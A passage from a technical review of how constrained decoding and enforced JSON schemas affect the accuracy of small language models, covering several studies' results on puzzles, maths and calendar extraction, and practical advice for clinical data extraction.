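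Constrained decoding didn't help when a model left something out. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B made only the web search, with or without a constraint. The schema accepted a list of one call, so the constraint didn't force the model to make the second. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls with XGrammar and received full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." An extracted list of medications could likewise omit an entry or contain a meaningless one and still fit the schema.

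Ray reports a "constraint tax", the accuracy a model loses when software enforces a schema. Three models with under 2 billion parameters answered 1,000 puzzles each, first with a prompt asking for JSON and then with an enforced schema that contained only an answer field. Schema validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

But the 19.7% includes correct answers in outputs that broke the schema. Joint accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. The effect was uneven across tasks, as the breakdown (in per cent) shows.

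| Task | Correct answers, prompt only | Joint accuracy, prompt only | Joint accuracy, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Tracking who holds an object | 29.0 | 29.0 | 16.5 |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8 | 27.2 | 33.3 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Calendar request in one answer field | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only object tracking shows a clear loss of usable answers. In arithmetic, the prompted models often gave the right number in an unusable object. Constrained decoding made the object usable, but it usually no longer contained the right number. The models also did very poorly on these puzzles. Random guessing would score about 50% on the true-or-false questions.

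The effect also varied by model, which the average doesn't show. Both Qwen2.5 models lost accuracy, but SmolLM2 1.7B gained. Enforcement raised the share of SmolLM2's outputs that were valid by 53.2 percentage points. Wrong answers made up 37.4 of those points, so joint accuracy rose by nearly 16. SmolLM2 had been so bad at producing JSON that enforcement was almost certain to help. Qwen2.5 3B, a larger model, lost 15.3 points of joint accuracy, so the loss isn't confined to the smallest models.

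Ray's results differ from Chavan's largely because Ray's puzzles required models to calculate an answer without writing down any steps, while most of Chavan's tasks required copying information or filling in a plausible object. Chavan's 14 tasks are also too few to detect a moderate loss. If a mask spoiled one record in 20, a test of 14 tasks would show no damage nearly half the time.

### The calendar errors

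Ray's second test is more worrying for extraction because it required almost no reasoning. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests, such as one for a 30-minute meeting with a named person on a given date, into calendar objects. Every output satisfied the schema with or without enforcement, but joint accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced it.

Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. In Ray's example, the request was for 30 minutes, but the object had 180. With duration excluded from the scoring, 198 of 200 enforced outputs were correct, compared with 191 of 200 prompted outputs. The constraint therefore did no general damage to the model's ability to copy values.

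The mask can't have forced the number, since it allows both 30 and 180. The engine may have imposed a different spacing or field order earlier in the object, changing the model's probabilities at that point. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that smaller models are more sensitive to the exact form a grammar requires. Duration was also the only integer field in the schema. The printed prompt doesn't contain the field names, yet every prompted output used them correctly, so the real prompt must have included more. It may also have differed between the two runs.

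Ray didn't test these explanations, and the result comes from one model and one schema. Changing the duration to a text field, or moving it to another position, would have been an easy way to learn more. The apixaban schema has an integer age and a numeric dose, so it makes sense to check those two fields first when turning on a constraint.

### *Let Me Speak Freely?* and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) started this debate. It compared free text, a prompt asking for a format, JSON mode and two-step extraction on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Stricter formats generally led to lower scores on three reasoning tasks, but JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification tasks. One of the classification tasks, choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, resembles filling a field that has a fixed list of values.

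Some of the paper's largest accuracy losses came from prompts alone, with no software enforcing the format, although people often cite it as evidence against constrained decoding. LLaMA 3 8B solved 75.1% of school maths problems in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified a schema. The two-step method scored almost the same as free text for most models.

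The order of the fields caused another large loss of accuracy. On a task that required joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and got the opposite result. With an enforced structure, accuracy was 78% on school maths (77% without), 77% on last letters (73% without) and 44% on tracking shuffled objects (41% without). Kurt works for .txt, the company behind Outlines, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his main criticism is easy to verify: one of the original JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, a schema or JSON. Kurt gave the model a worked example and a reasoning field before the answer field. His gains are small, though, and the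 4 points on last letters amount to six of the test's 150 questions.

Castillo (2024) gave a more neutral reply in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*. He found that Google's software sorted the keys of a schema alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Renaming "answer" to "solution" restored the intended order. With that change and better prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on school maths with an enforced schema and 93.7% with free text. Tam and colleagues had measured 47.8% with an enforced schema. Enforcement still scored lower than free text in five of six comparisons, mostly by about a point, but by 11 points on shuffled objects without examples in the prompt.

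These results are from 2024 and the models are outdated, but the lesson about field order still applies. If a schema asks whether a patient had a symptom, the field for the supporting excerpt should come before the true-or-false field, as it did in Wiest and colleagues' grammar. The programmer should also check the order in the actual output, because software between the schema and the model may have changed it.

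### Letting the model draft first

The usual remedy is to let the model write freely before applying the constraint. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single run. The model reasons in ordinary language until it produces a trigger token, and the software then turns on the constraint. Ray's delayed packaging uses two steps instead.

Ray tried several arrangements on four small models, with 20 examples per type of puzzle.

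| Arrangement | Schema validity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema, reasoning field and answer | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Delayed packaging | 100.0% | 40.7% |

Adding a reasoning field to the schema produced most of the improvement. Ray also reports 91.5% for delayed packaging on the calendar task, but this had to match the prompted run's score because it only rewrites that run's objects as JSON.

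Reddy and colleagues studied draft-conditioned constrained decoding, in which the model first writes a draft answer freely, then writes the final output with the draft in its prompt and the schema enforced. The mask works as usual, but the model assigns much higher probability to the required object because the prompt already contains a finished answer. On MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, the draft raised Llama 3.2 1B's average feasible mass, the probability it assigns to output the schema allows, from 0.46 to 0.82.

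The table gives joint accuracy, in per cent, on school maths (GSM8K) and MATH500. The 1B and 8B models are Llama, the others Qwen2.5.

| Model | GSM8K, prompt only | GSM8K, constrained | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, prompt only | MATH500, constrained | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.5 | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 13.3 | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
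| 3B | 59.1 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 80.1 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 76.8 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 91.1 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting first scored higher in every comparison, and the smaller models tended to gain most. The schema for these problems already had a field for reasoning steps, so the gain can't come only from giving the model room to reason. Extra tokens don't fully explain it either, since the 8B model scored 32.2% on MATH500 with a draft and 28.6% without one when the total number of tokens was the same.

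Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mask. On MATH500, the 7B model answered 71.4% of problems correctly with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt described the schema, and 43.6% when the software enforced it. But the first two figures count correct answers in any format, and when the answer also had to be valid, prompting alone reached only 40.4%. As in Ray's puzzles, many of the correct answers lost under the mask were ones a program couldn't have read anyway. In the table, constrained decoding scores below prompting alone in only two of the 12 comparisons.

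The second stage also makes mistakes. On MATH500, when the draft was correct, the final answer was correct only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The second stage almost never corrected a wrong draft. The method took about 13% longer than constrained decoding alone with the 7B model and 36% longer with the 1B model. These times come from running many problems together on a powerful server card, so the slowdown may be different on a laptop.

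The evidence that the draft needs a separate stage is weaker. A 1.5B reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH500 with no required format. It scored 51.2% when constrained decoding began after its reasoning, and 62.6% when a second model wrote the final JSON object from its draft. But the second model was a general Qwen2.5 model, which may be better at writing JSON.

### What carries over to extraction

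These experiments used maths, logic and short summaries. Most values appear explicitly in the apixaban note, so a draft would mostly repeat it. The earlier extraction results are consistent with this. Enforcement hardly changed the share of correct records in LLMStructBench, although it made wrong values more common. A second formatting call in CienaLLM left the average F1 about the same.

Some fields require reasoning. A note may say that the patient started apixaban "three weeks before admission", or give four blood pressures when the schema requires only the latest. For these fields, placing a short reasoning or evidence field before the value is a sensible first step because it needs only one run of the model. If errors remain, it is worth testing a full draft followed by a second prompt that includes both the draft and the original note.

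Data types are harder to give advice on. Forcing a number fixed the prices on Chavan's receipt, but Ray's errors were concentrated in an integer field. Reddy and colleagues also found lower accuracy in maths when the answer had to be an integer instead of a string. On GSM8K, the constrained 1.5B model fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report that the 3B model fell from 81.6% to 63.0%, but in their main results 81.6% is the 7B model's score, and the 3B model scores 73.2% with the same set-up. The real fall was probably about 10 points. If a numeric field causes trouble, the schema can accept a string of digits, and code can convert it to a number afterwards.

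Anyone running an open-weight model can check whether the mask damages the output by processing the same notes with and without it, using greedy decoding and an identical prompt. The two outputs should match up to the first token that the mask blocks. A difference that begins at a code fence is expected, but if it begins inside a date or a dose, a person needs to check the note. The software can also record the feasible mass at each step and flag records where it drops sharply within a value. On MATH500, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between total log feasible mass and the correctness of the final answer. Feasible mass has not yet been tested as a predictor of errors in extracted fields, and it would miss an error like the 180-minute meeting if the model had assigned the wrong number a high probability.
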